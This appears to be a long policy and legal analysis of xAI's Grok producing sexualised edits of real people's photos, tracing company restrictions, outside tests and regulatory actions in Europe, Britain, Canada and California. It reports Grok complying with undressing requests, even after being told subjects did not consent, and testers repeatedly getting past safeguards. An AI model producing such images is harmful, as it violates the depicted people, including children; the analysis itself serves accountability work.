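| Date | Restriction | Who announced or imposed it | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can make or edit images | X or xAI, depending on the account | The @grok bot, but not the app or website |
| 14 or 15 January | Nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing | X | The @grok bot, worldwide |
| 14 or 15 January | Nobody can generate images of real people in revealing clothing where that is illegal | X, which added that xAI would do the same in the Grok app | X and, in theory, the app, in the countries concerned |

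Conger and her colleagues attributed the paid limit to X, while Engadget and Common Sense Media attributed it to xAI. The limit sharply reduced the number of images. It also meant the companies were charging for a feature they already knew people were abusing, although paying users are easier to identify.

A limit by country is poorly suited to a public platform because it depends on where the person making the request is, while a post on X can appear anywhere. Unless X also hides the result abroad, an image that is legal where it was made can reach readers in a country where it is illegal. The limit also left the standalone Grok app largely open to Americans. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that, after the announcement, the Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app.

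The best evidence that the restrictions helped is a later AI Forensics sample, which the Canadian commissioner cites. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half around the new year. The worldwide block on edits could not yet have had much effect. The limit to paying users may explain part of the fall, but it should mainly have reduced the number of images, not the share that were sexual. xAI may also have quietly tightened its filters, or people may have lost interest.

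Later tests kept finding failures:

- On 15 January, Common Sense Media found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. The bot was supposed to be closed to free users by then, so either the paid limit had holes or the testers used the app or website.
- In the following week, the bot mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in somewhat less revealing clothes.
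- In February, Grok made sexualised images of people even after reporters told it that the subjects did not consent, and in April NBC News found that it was still posting sexualised images of actors and pop stars in public. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) describes both tests.
- In June, WIRED found explicit deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. That month Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported new research with similar results.
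- In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material (Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*).

These tests show that people could still get past the safeguards, but none of them measured how often. A product that refuses 99% of such requests can still comply with one from a journalist who keeps trying for an afternoon. Repeating the large counts of January would show how often the safeguards fail, but nobody seems to have done this. The Canadian commissioner reached a similar position in June, finding that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked.

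### The safety staff and their warnings

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two insiders whom Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team worked to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. That work is much closer to the subject of xAI's safety framework than to image abuse, so the team's size is not a good measure of how many people worked on image abuse. A separate small group of senior staff shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behaviour.

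Three of those senior people announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led work on safety in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. The button appeared about three weeks later. Their reasons for leaving are unclear. One of Gold's sources said that around the same time Musk held a meeting at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine.

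People inside both companies had foreseen the problem. Two of the Post's sources said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress people from the spring of 2025 onwards, and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post about the bot answering such requests got more than 27 million views, so by then the companies could have learned of the problem from public sources.

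The merger had not given X's safety staff much say over Grok. Gold's sources said the staff had little or no oversight of what the bot posted, and the Post's sources said the staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. Their tools were also poorly suited to the problem, because platforms usually find child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which would not include a picture Grok had just made. In November, X had reportedly laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

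Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may resent the company. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats, from The Verge, a former employee's remark that there was "zero safety whatsoever". That is plainly an exaggeration, since xAI did have filters and refusal training. But CNN and the Post reported much the same thing, and the Post also obtained internal documents. xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions and sent CNN only its automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

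Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan a picture for a child and make the model more cautious if it finds one. This slows responses, takes more computing power and leads to some refusals of harmless requests. Those drawbacks would have mattered to xAI, because Musk was pushing staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Daily downloads of the app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December. xAI later advertised new safety jobs, including one for detecting abuse and threats to children.

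### A new framework in the middle of it

xAI's August 2025 framework was in force when the edit button went live. The company published its replacement on 30 December, two days after it had begun to investigate the images and one day before Musk's posts. A few clauses in the December text come close to the feature.

xAI wrote that its framework covers "significant risks, including catastrophic risks", so on its face it was not limited to catastrophes. The images were certainly malicious use in the ordinary sense, but xAI wrote the measures under that heading for weapons and cyberattacks. If xAI had applied its weapons-query limit of 1 in 20 to requests to undress people, and the insider's estimate of 90% was right, the bot's rate would have been 18 times the limit.

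The basic refusal policy, which covers seriously harmful crimes, is a better fit. A strict reader could say that it covered the feature, at least for sexual images of real children, and that Grok violated it. The case is weaker for adults, because many of the pictures showed people in swimwear. xAI had set no test of whether its image tools followed the policy, so a violation would not have delayed the button's release.

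The new duty to watch comments on X covered only "critical incidents", which the framework defines as events on the scale of mass casualties or a model escaping control, and even for those a shutdown was optional. Large numbers of people on X were complaining about the images, and the companies noticed on 28 December, but Grok kept editing photographs for another 11 days before the first restriction.

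So one clause arguably covered part of the harm, but none required xAI to test the feature, delay it or switch it off. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the EU's platform law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to Mondaq, the privacy assessment for Grok Imagine was not ready until March 2026, eight months after the tool's launch.

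Both companies told the Canadian commissioner that users were responsible for getting the consent of the people in the pictures. X Corp. argued that a user who instructs @grok "initiated and determined" any use of personal information. xAI argued that the person who typed the request was the one collecting and disclosing the information. The commissioner rejected these arguments because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He held that his findings applied equally to both companies.

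## European and British regulators and the company each pursues

Canadian privacy law covers any business that handles personal information, so the Canadian commissioner could hold both xAI and X Corp. responsible for the sexualised images. Several European and British authorities are instead using laws written for online platforms and have mainly pursued X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that provides X in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

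Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), is the clearest exception. On 3 February 2026, it opened investigations into both XIUC and X.AI LLC, the company that offered Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) notified only XIUC when it opened its own inquiry two weeks later. Its earlier inquiry, announced in April 2025, also concerns XIUC, although it covers the use of Europeans' posts to train models that xAI developed (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

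Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, also names XIUC on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The European Commission refers simply to X in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). French prosecutors summoned Musk himself, Reuters reported.

| Authority | Whom it names | Law | Conduct at issue | Latest known step |
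|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, first case | XIUC, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings, Musk | Digital Services Act | Blue checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025, now before a court |
| European Commission, Grok case | X | Digital Services Act | Adding Grok to X, possibly without assessing the risks | Still open in December 2026 |
| Ofcom | XIUC | Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content on X, including intimate images made with Grok | Open, narrowed in October 2026 |
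| ICO | XIUC, X.AI LLC | UK data protection law | Use of personal data to make sexualised images | Opened February 2026 |
| Data Protection Commission | XIUC | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Sexualised images made and published on X | Opened February 2026 |
| Data Protection Commission | XIUC | GDPR | Training Grok on public posts | Opened April 2025 |
| Paris prosecutors | Musk | French criminal law | Alleged algorithmic abuse, fraudulent data extraction and complicity in distributing child abuse material | Musk ignored a summons in April 2026 |

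Of these seven proceedings, only the Commission's first case is known to have ended in a penalty, and that case did not concern Grok.

### Grok and X's risk reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, which the Commission designates from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated X in April 2023. Article 34 requires the provider of such a platform to assess the systemic risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", or from how people use the service. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and victims of gender-based violence. The provider must assess them every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable measures against the risks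 it finds. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies these two articles as the basis of the Grok case.

The duty to assess a feature before launch may matter more than the annual report. Grok's image features reached X in stages from August 2024, and any of those stages might have needed its own assessment. The Commission is investigating whether X carried out an assessment and sent it to the Commission before deployment.

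Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have included it in its three annual risk reports. She also found that X understood the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access. Even if X did both perfectly, an adult could still find a photograph of a child who has no account and ask Grok to undress her.

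Her conclusion seems right for the public bot, and X would have trouble escaping it by calling the bot somebody else's product. Consider the three versions of Grok that the Canadian commissioner distinguished:

- The private Grok chat inside X is the easiest case. X Corp. provides it under X's own terms, so it is hard to see how it could be outside X's service.
- xAI operates the @grok account. X could argue that it is just an account, like one belonging to a newspaper. But Article 34 also covers risks from the use people make of the platform, and the bot's posts appear on X, where X's systems rank and display them.
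- The standalone app and website are the hardest case. They are not part of X, and X could reasonably say that it does not have to assess another company's website. This argument weakened when X's "Edit Image" button began sending users there.

X also had reason to consider the risks of generative AI well before January 2026. On 14 March 2024, the European Commission sent it a formal request for information about the risks of spreading AI-generated content, and X replied in two letters that April. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which ended the first case, records this exchange but not what X wrote.

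X has set out its general position on these duties most fully in the first case, where it argued that only the entity "concretely providing" the service in the EU can fulfil them, which meant XIUC. In September 2024 it also argued that Musk's other companies, apart from X Holdings, were active in markets unrelated to X. This was a poor description of xAI, one of the companies the Commission had named, because Grok was already built into X.

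After the merger, X told the Commission that X Corp. would continue to operate independently of xAI's operating company and that XIUC would have exclusive authority over decisions about providing X in the EU. X presumably meant this to keep regulators' attention on the Irish company and away from its owners. But it makes the Grok case harder for X, because if XIUC alone decides how X works in Europe, then XIUC decided to offer Grok to Europeans and should have assessed the risks.

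A fairer defence is that the law was unclear. The DSA does not define "related systems", and the examples in Article 34 are mainly the older parts of a social network, such as recommendations, moderation and advertising. A company filing its first report in September 2023, two months before Grok's preview, had no chatbot to assess. The defence weakens with each later report. It is weakest for the bot's ability to edit strangers' photographs, because X's own safety teams were reportedly warning management about that kind of abuse.

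The Commission has described the relationship between the companies in a way that favours its case. Its full announcement, which IT-Online reprinted, calls Grok a tool "developed by the provider of X". SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a report for technology lawyers, uses the same words. XIUC did not develop Grok, so the description is accurate only if "the provider of X" means a wider group that includes xAI, which is one of the points X.AI Holdings disputes in court.

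The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation of how X manages the risks of its recommendations. X lists recommendations among the features that Grok powers, so the investigation may also cover an xAI model.

At the beginning of December 2026, the Grok case was ten months old, which is not especially slow by the Commission's standards. In X's first case, the Commission took seven months to reach preliminary findings and another 17 to decide. In a case against Meta over scam advertisements, it took 31 months to reach preliminary findings (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case also concerns the quality of risk assessments. Meta had mentioned scams in its reports, but the Commission still found its analysis inadequate. If the Commission holds X to the same standard, leaving Grok out altogether should be an easier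 breach to prove.

Vergnolle calls the case a test of whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Commission has had a stronger option throughout, which is to order interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. Its decision to open the case prevents national DSA regulators from acting on the same suspected breaches, even if the Commission does nothing.

### Whom the €120 million decision was addressed to

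The December 2025 decision is the best available guide to whom the Commission might hold responsible for Grok. The Commission did not publish it. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the text at the end of January, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

The Commission fined X separately for three breaches: €45 million for selling "verified" status in a way that misled users, €35 million for its unreliable public record of advertisements, and €40 million for denying researchers access to public data. The third breach is also relevant to Grok because outside researchers produced most of the evidence about what the bot was posting. Fabbri notes that X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data as of May 2024.

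The Commission addressed the decision to XIUC, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Elon Musk. They are jointly and severally liable, which means that the Commission can collect the whole amount from any of them. It reached this result in several steps:

1. The DSA imposes duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word.
2. The purpose of the law is to make services safer, and a subsidiary that carries out its parent's decisions cannot guarantee this by itself. A provider can therefore be a single economic unit made up of several companies and the person who controls them.
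3. EU competition law presumes that a parent owning all of a subsidiary exercises decisive influence over it, unless the parent proves otherwise. X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which indirectly owned all of XIUC.
4. Musk controlled X.AI Holdings. The Commission also cited his posts announcing changes to the checkmarks and to the price of data access as signs that he made such decisions personally.

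In July 2024 the Commission treated Musk and every company he controlled as the provider, including SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company. It later narrowed the definition to those companies above XIUC in the chain of ownership that it considered necessary. SpaceX bought X.AI Holdings two months after the decision, so by the Commission's reasoning about full ownership, SpaceX probably belongs in the definition again.

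xAI's operating company is not among the four. The holding company named in the decision owned both businesses, but the company that trained Grok was a sister of X Corp. and had no part in blue checkmarks. Reaching a sister company takes a further argument. X had relied on *Sumal*, a 2021 judgment of the EU's highest court, for the principle that companies in a group should not pay for infringements unconnected to their own business. The European Commission replied that *Sumal* concerns a subsidiary's liability for its parent, whereas the decision held parents liable for their subsidiary, for which no such connection is necessary.

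The judgment could help the Commission more than X in the Grok case. Under *Sumal*, a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's conduct if both belong to one economic unit and there is a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement. xAI's business is making Grok, and the alleged infringement is the failure to assess Grok. A court would have to extend the rule from parents to sister companies, or first treat the holding company as the infringer. But the specific link, which was missing for checkmarks, would be obvious for Grok.

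The Commission may not need to name xAI if X.AI Holdings, its new parent or Musk is part of the provider, because it could address an order to any of them, and each has power over both the platform and the model. The Commission seems to have had this kind of control in mind when it wrote that a parent's influence generally extends to "the technology underlying that interface".

The definition of the provider also determines the maximum fine, which is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover for each infringement. X gave the Commission turnover figures only for X Holdings, and the released text omits them. But the Commission states that even the €120 million total is below 6% of that turnover, which means turnover was more than €2 billion in 2024 (€120 million ÷ 0.06). The limit in the Grok case would be much higher if the provider included SpaceX.

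### The challenge in Luxembourg

X.AI Holdings sued in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the case, lists eight grounds. In the first three, the company argues that the Commission never designated it, that "provider" does not cover everyone connected to a service through shareholdings, and that the concept of a single economic unit does not apply in DSA cases. It adds that, even if the concept did apply, the Commission did not prove that Musk and the three companies formed such a unit.

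The procedural arguments may be a greater threat to this fine. The Commission sent its preliminary findings in July 2024 to XIUC (under its old name), X Holdings and Musk. X.AI Holdings, which did not own X until March 2025, complains that the Commission never properly notified it of the case. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed. The infringements ran for at least 27 months, and X.AI Holdings owned X for only the last eight.

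A win on these points would not necessarily help X in a case about Grok. The company could escape the checkmark fine because it became the owner late, but it already owned both businesses when the @grok account began editing photographs around April 2025. A ruling that "provider" means XIUC alone would weaken the Commission's position far more. The Commission could still fine XIUC for failing to assess Grok, but it would lose its most direct way of reaching the people who control the model.

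The United States has taken X's side. On 24 September, the Justice Department said it had applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Brett Shumate, the head of its civil division, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that are not present or operating in its jurisdiction. That objection has some merit for the American holding companies, but it hardly applies to XIUC, which is in Dublin, or to a service that tens of millions of Europeans use. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the evidence was solid and the court would decide.

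X has complied in part despite the challenge. In July, the Commission approved X's plan to correct some of its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The decision required this plan for X's advertising records and researchers' access, so it does not cover Grok.

### What Ofcom can and cannot investigate

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires the provider of a platform to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce that risk, and remove illegal posts quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

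On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was not investigating xAI. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users encounter content from other users, is a search service, or publishes pornography. Even then, the Act generally does not cover an image that the chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok's creation of illegal images.

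Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, slightly overstates this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate its age checks, because a service that publishes pornography must prevent children from seeing it. Ofcom could therefore examine children's access to explicit images on grok.com, but not Grok's creation of illegal images of children.

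The public bot is different because it posts on X. Under section 55 of the Act, a bot can count as a user if it interacts with users' content and the provider of the platform does not control it. X's insistence that xAI is a separate company could weaken X's position, because if xAI controls @grok, the bot is probably a user and its posts are ordinary user content, which X has to police. If X controls the bot, it is not a user, but the person who asked for the picture may still count as having made the picture with an automated tool.

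According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced an audit of how X and Grok on X work in practice, in which its researchers would use both through Ofcom's own accounts in February and March. In May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on how it handles British users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. These commitments do not seem to cover Grok's prompt or training.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the Grok case to illegal content, setting aside its questions about children's exposure to harmful content without making findings. It had discovered that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, which X had fixed when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom noted that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Narrowing the case was probably sensible, because the remaining issues are closer to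 the original complaint. But after nine months, Ofcom had not yet made a provisional finding about Grok. It promised another update before the end of the year.

Under British criminal law, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created, according to Ofcom's February update. The offence applies to the person who types the request, and xAI and X argued in Canada that this person is the one responsible.

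### Data protection and the maker of the model

Data protection law fits Grok better in some ways. It applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, whether they run a platform or train a model. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and so is a fake picture of her in a bikini.

This is why the ICO could name both companies. It is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok's "design and deployment". It plans to look at technical design choices and the model's safeguards. Of the British and European proceedings about the images, this one most clearly targets every step from the model to the post. The ICO can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but when it opened the case it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach.

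The Irish inquiry names only XIUC but is also broad in subject, covering the lawfulness of the processing, privacy by design, and the duty to assess high-risk uses of data in advance. X could have difficulty showing that it met the last duty, because the privacy assessment for Grok Imagine was not ready until eight months after launch. The Data Protection Commission leads the inquiry because XIUC is based in Ireland, which makes the commission that company's lead authority throughout the EU. A company with no establishment in the EU has no single lead authority, and any national regulator may investigate it. If xAI is in that position, the Irish inquiry into XIUC does not prevent other regulators from pursuing xAI.

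The 2025 inquiry into training data concerns the opposite flow, in which XIUC supplied posts that xAI used to train Grok. Naming XIUC makes sense if the main question is whether Europeans' posts could lawfully leave the platform for training. It is less useful if the regulator wants something removed from the model, since XIUC cannot retrain Grok.

SpaceX's draft prospectus warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries like these, and gave the Irish investigation of February 2026 as an example, Reuters reported. The warning does not mean this is likely, because American companies have to disclose even fairly remote risks.

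The Paris case depends least on how the companies are organised. Criminal prosecutors can pursue a person for what he did or encouraged, whichever company employed him. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report from March 2026 that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. That would be very hard to prove, but if prosecutors succeeded, it would matter much less whether XIUC or xAI controlled the bot.

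### The AI Act and the code xAI partly signed

The EU's AI Act regulates xAI directly, as the developer of a model. Since August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance and, since August 2026, has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

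Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. It must still meet the transparency and copyright duties, but has to show that it does so in some other way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign any of it.

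The chapter xAI signed commits it to writing and following a safety framework, so a regulator can now ask about what had been a voluntary policy. The four main risks in xAI's June 2026 framework also come from the chapter, and they do not include sexual abuse or hate speech. Signatories must consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but only if they are systemic, meaning that they arise from the most capable models and have a large effect on the European market.

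It is therefore doubtful that the AI Act's safety duties covered the image edits. Grok's main language model is very probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, but the pictures came from Grok Imagine, a separate model whose training compute xAI has not disclosed. If Grok Imagine was below the threshold, xAI had documentation and copyright duties for it but no duty to assess its systemic risks, unless the Commission designated it. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, and xAI released both Grok 4 and Grok Imagine in July 2025. Grok 4.1 and its successors came out later, though xAI could argue that some of them are only updates to an older model.

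The duty to report serious incidents might reach further. The Act counts a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, and personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. So if the Irish regulator finds that the images broke data protection law, someone could argue that the maker of a systemic-risk model should have reported them to the AI Office. That argument would be weak if only Grok Imagine was at fault, but more reasonable if the language model had processed the request to undress a stranger and passed it on to the image tool.

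A more direct rule, the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, took effect under the AI Act in the first week of December 2026. The obvious targets are dedicated apps that undress people in photographs. Grok is a harder case because it is a general chatbot with an image tool, and almost all of its uses are legal. The ban will affect Grok only to the extent that it covers general tools with weak safeguards. Its definition of an intimate image will also matter, since most of Grok's pictures stopped short of nudity.

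Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response, because the Commission had done so little with the existing law. She has a point about Grok on X, where the DSA already required X to deal with illegal images. But a rule for AI tools can also cover a standalone app or a website with a few thousand users, which the DSA's duties for very large platforms do not.

### Between the platform and the model

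| Part of Grok | DSA risk assessment | Online Safety Act, illegal content | Data protection law | AI Act model duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies from @grok | Yes, for X | Probably, for X | Yes | Yes, for xAI |
| Private Grok chat inside X | Yes, for X | Mostly only when someone shares the result | Yes | Yes, for xAI |
| Standalone app and website | Only if a "related system" of X | Only for shared content or search results | Yes | Yes, for xAI |
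| The model before release | No | No | If trained on personal data | Yes, for xAI |

Regulation overlaps most for the public bot, since four kinds of law apply to a single reply from @grok and at least five authorities could ask about it. The clearest gap in regulation is for the standalone app, particularly in Britain, where the app could make an illegal image in private without breaching any platform duty that Ofcom enforces.

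The overlap between the AI Act and the DSA also contains a less visible gap. Recital 118, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the AI Act, is meant to spare companies that build models into large platforms from assessing the same risk twice. Under the recital, a model embedded in a very large platform falls under the DSA's risk-management system. Its duties under the AI Act should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Recitals are not binding, but courts and regulators use them to interpret a law.

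The presumption makes sense if the platform has assessed the model's risks. But xAI could rely on X's risk reports while X leaves Grok out of them because xAI makes it. Nothing public suggests that xAI has made this argument. If it did, a regulator could convincingly reply that the drafters can hardly have meant to excuse a model because of an assessment that nobody carried out. The Commission enforces both laws and could close this gap by stating that the presumption applies only when the platform's reports cover the model.

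Edits to Grok's system prompt raise a similar problem. The AI Act's general-purpose duties concern the model, which a new prompt leaves unchanged. The DSA requires an assessment before a feature with a critical impact goes live, and the Online Safety Act requires one before any significant change to the service's design or operation. An instruction that makes a public bot match the tone of hateful posts could meet either test. But those duties apply to XIUC in Dublin, while the people who edit the prompt work for xAI. To comply, XIUC would need advance notice of edits and the power to delay them, yet X's safety staff reportedly had little say over Grok.

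## American law, California's framework duty and the lawsuits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to the company that develops a model, unlike the European and British platform laws. It requires large companies that train the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after Musk shared his bikini picture, and made xAI's previously voluntary framework mandatory in California.

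### What SB 53 requires

The Act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised that figure from $100 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

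The revenue test includes affiliates (companies under common control), which may have made xAI "large". In late 2024 xAI's own sales were far below the $500 million threshold, while X's were well above it. The duties still fall on xAI as the developer. xAI seems to accept that the law covers it. It declared compliance in December 2025, and SpaceX's draft prospectus named the Act among xAI's regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

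A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four main duties:

- publishing a framework on the company's website
- publishing a report on each new frontier model before releasing it
- sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- reporting critical safety incidents to the same office.

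According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the developer has 15 days to report an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

According to the official digest of the bill, available from CalMatters, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The duty to implement is important because the Act penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

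The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Employees can sue separately over retaliation under the whistleblower protections described in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It is unclear whether these protections would help the former engineer who alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok, because they mostly cover staff who warn of catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

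For six months, SB 53 made the two numerical limits in xAI's December 2025 framework legally enforceable. Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the limit on dishonesty in August 2025 without breaking any law. If xAI had released it in February 2026, California could have sought a penalty, although xAI could have argued that its framework allowed benefits to outweigh a bad score. Grok 4.20, whose model card was published during those six months, passed. xAI removed both numerical limits in its June 2026 framework. The Act requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not stop the company from weakening its commitments.

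The ban on false statements could still apply to the Grok 4.6 card, which cites safety thresholds that the public framework does not contain. If an internal document sets those thresholds, the statement may be true, and the Act lets companies withhold details to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided they describe what they removed and why. If no such document exists, the false statement would be one of the easier violations to prove. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes greater transparency about thresholds as one of the law's purposes, and citing thresholds without stating them does little to serve that purpose.

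### Applying the definition of catastrophe

Under the definition of catastrophic risk that xAI copied into its December framework, a single incident must combine harm on the scale shown in the table below with at least one of the three kinds of conduct in the table's last rows. The definition covers cyberattacks and lists four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm.

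| Condition | Prompt changes, February and May 2025 | Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the law in force? | No | No | From 1 January |
| Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage? | No | No | No known deaths; psychological injury arguable |
| A single incident? | Each edit, yes | Probably | Doubtful, with so many separate requests |
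| Expert help with a weapon of mass destruction? | No | No | No |
| A listed crime without human oversight? | No | No | No, users asked for the images |
| Evading control? | No, Grok followed the edited prompt | No, xAI switched the bot off | No |

The sexual images come closest to a "catastrophe". They affected far more than 50 people, and a lawyer could argue that severe psychological harm is a serious injury. But making a sexual image of someone is not among the listed crimes, and Grok made the images because people asked for them. Grok Imagine also may not be a frontier model, since xAI has not disclosed its training compute. These obstacles would be the same for three thousand images or three million.

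The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. One kind of critical incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The person who edited the reply bot's prompt in May 2025 did not access or change the weights. If somebody made the same kind of edit today, xAI would probably not have to report it, even if one of the bot's replies contributed to a person's death.

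Legislators deliberately limited SB 53 to extreme risks that other laws did not already cover, after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would be unfair to criticise the Act for not regulating bikini pictures, but its narrow scope also means that xAI's compliance is weak evidence that Grok is safe on X.

The December framework, as written, was not limited to catastrophes, and it included xAI's basic refusal policy. California could therefore make a more ambitious argument, that Grok broke that policy when it sexualised pictures of children in January 2026 and that the Act punishes any failure by a company to follow its own framework. xAI's best answer is that the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so other promises in the same document have no legal force under the Act. xAI probably has the stronger argument, because otherwise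 a company could reduce its legal exposure by deleting every promise that the law did not require.

California does not appear to have used SB 53 against xAI in the law's first eleven months. The state's attorney general has relied on other laws.

### The attorneys general

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation of the sexual images in mid-January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. He demanded that it stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He addressed the letter only to xAI, although much of the distribution took place on X. A month later his office was still investigating and building an AI accountability programme, he told Reuters in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In a longer version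 of the interview in The Standard, he said his office wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

Other attorneys general wrote to xAI jointly that January. They acknowledged that its first restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images, but they wanted assurances that the safeguards would last. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they suspected that the ability to make such images was "a feature, not a bug". They also asked xAI to honour removal requests before the federal Take It Down Act made this compulsory in May. The Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps victims who find an image but does not stop Grok from making one.

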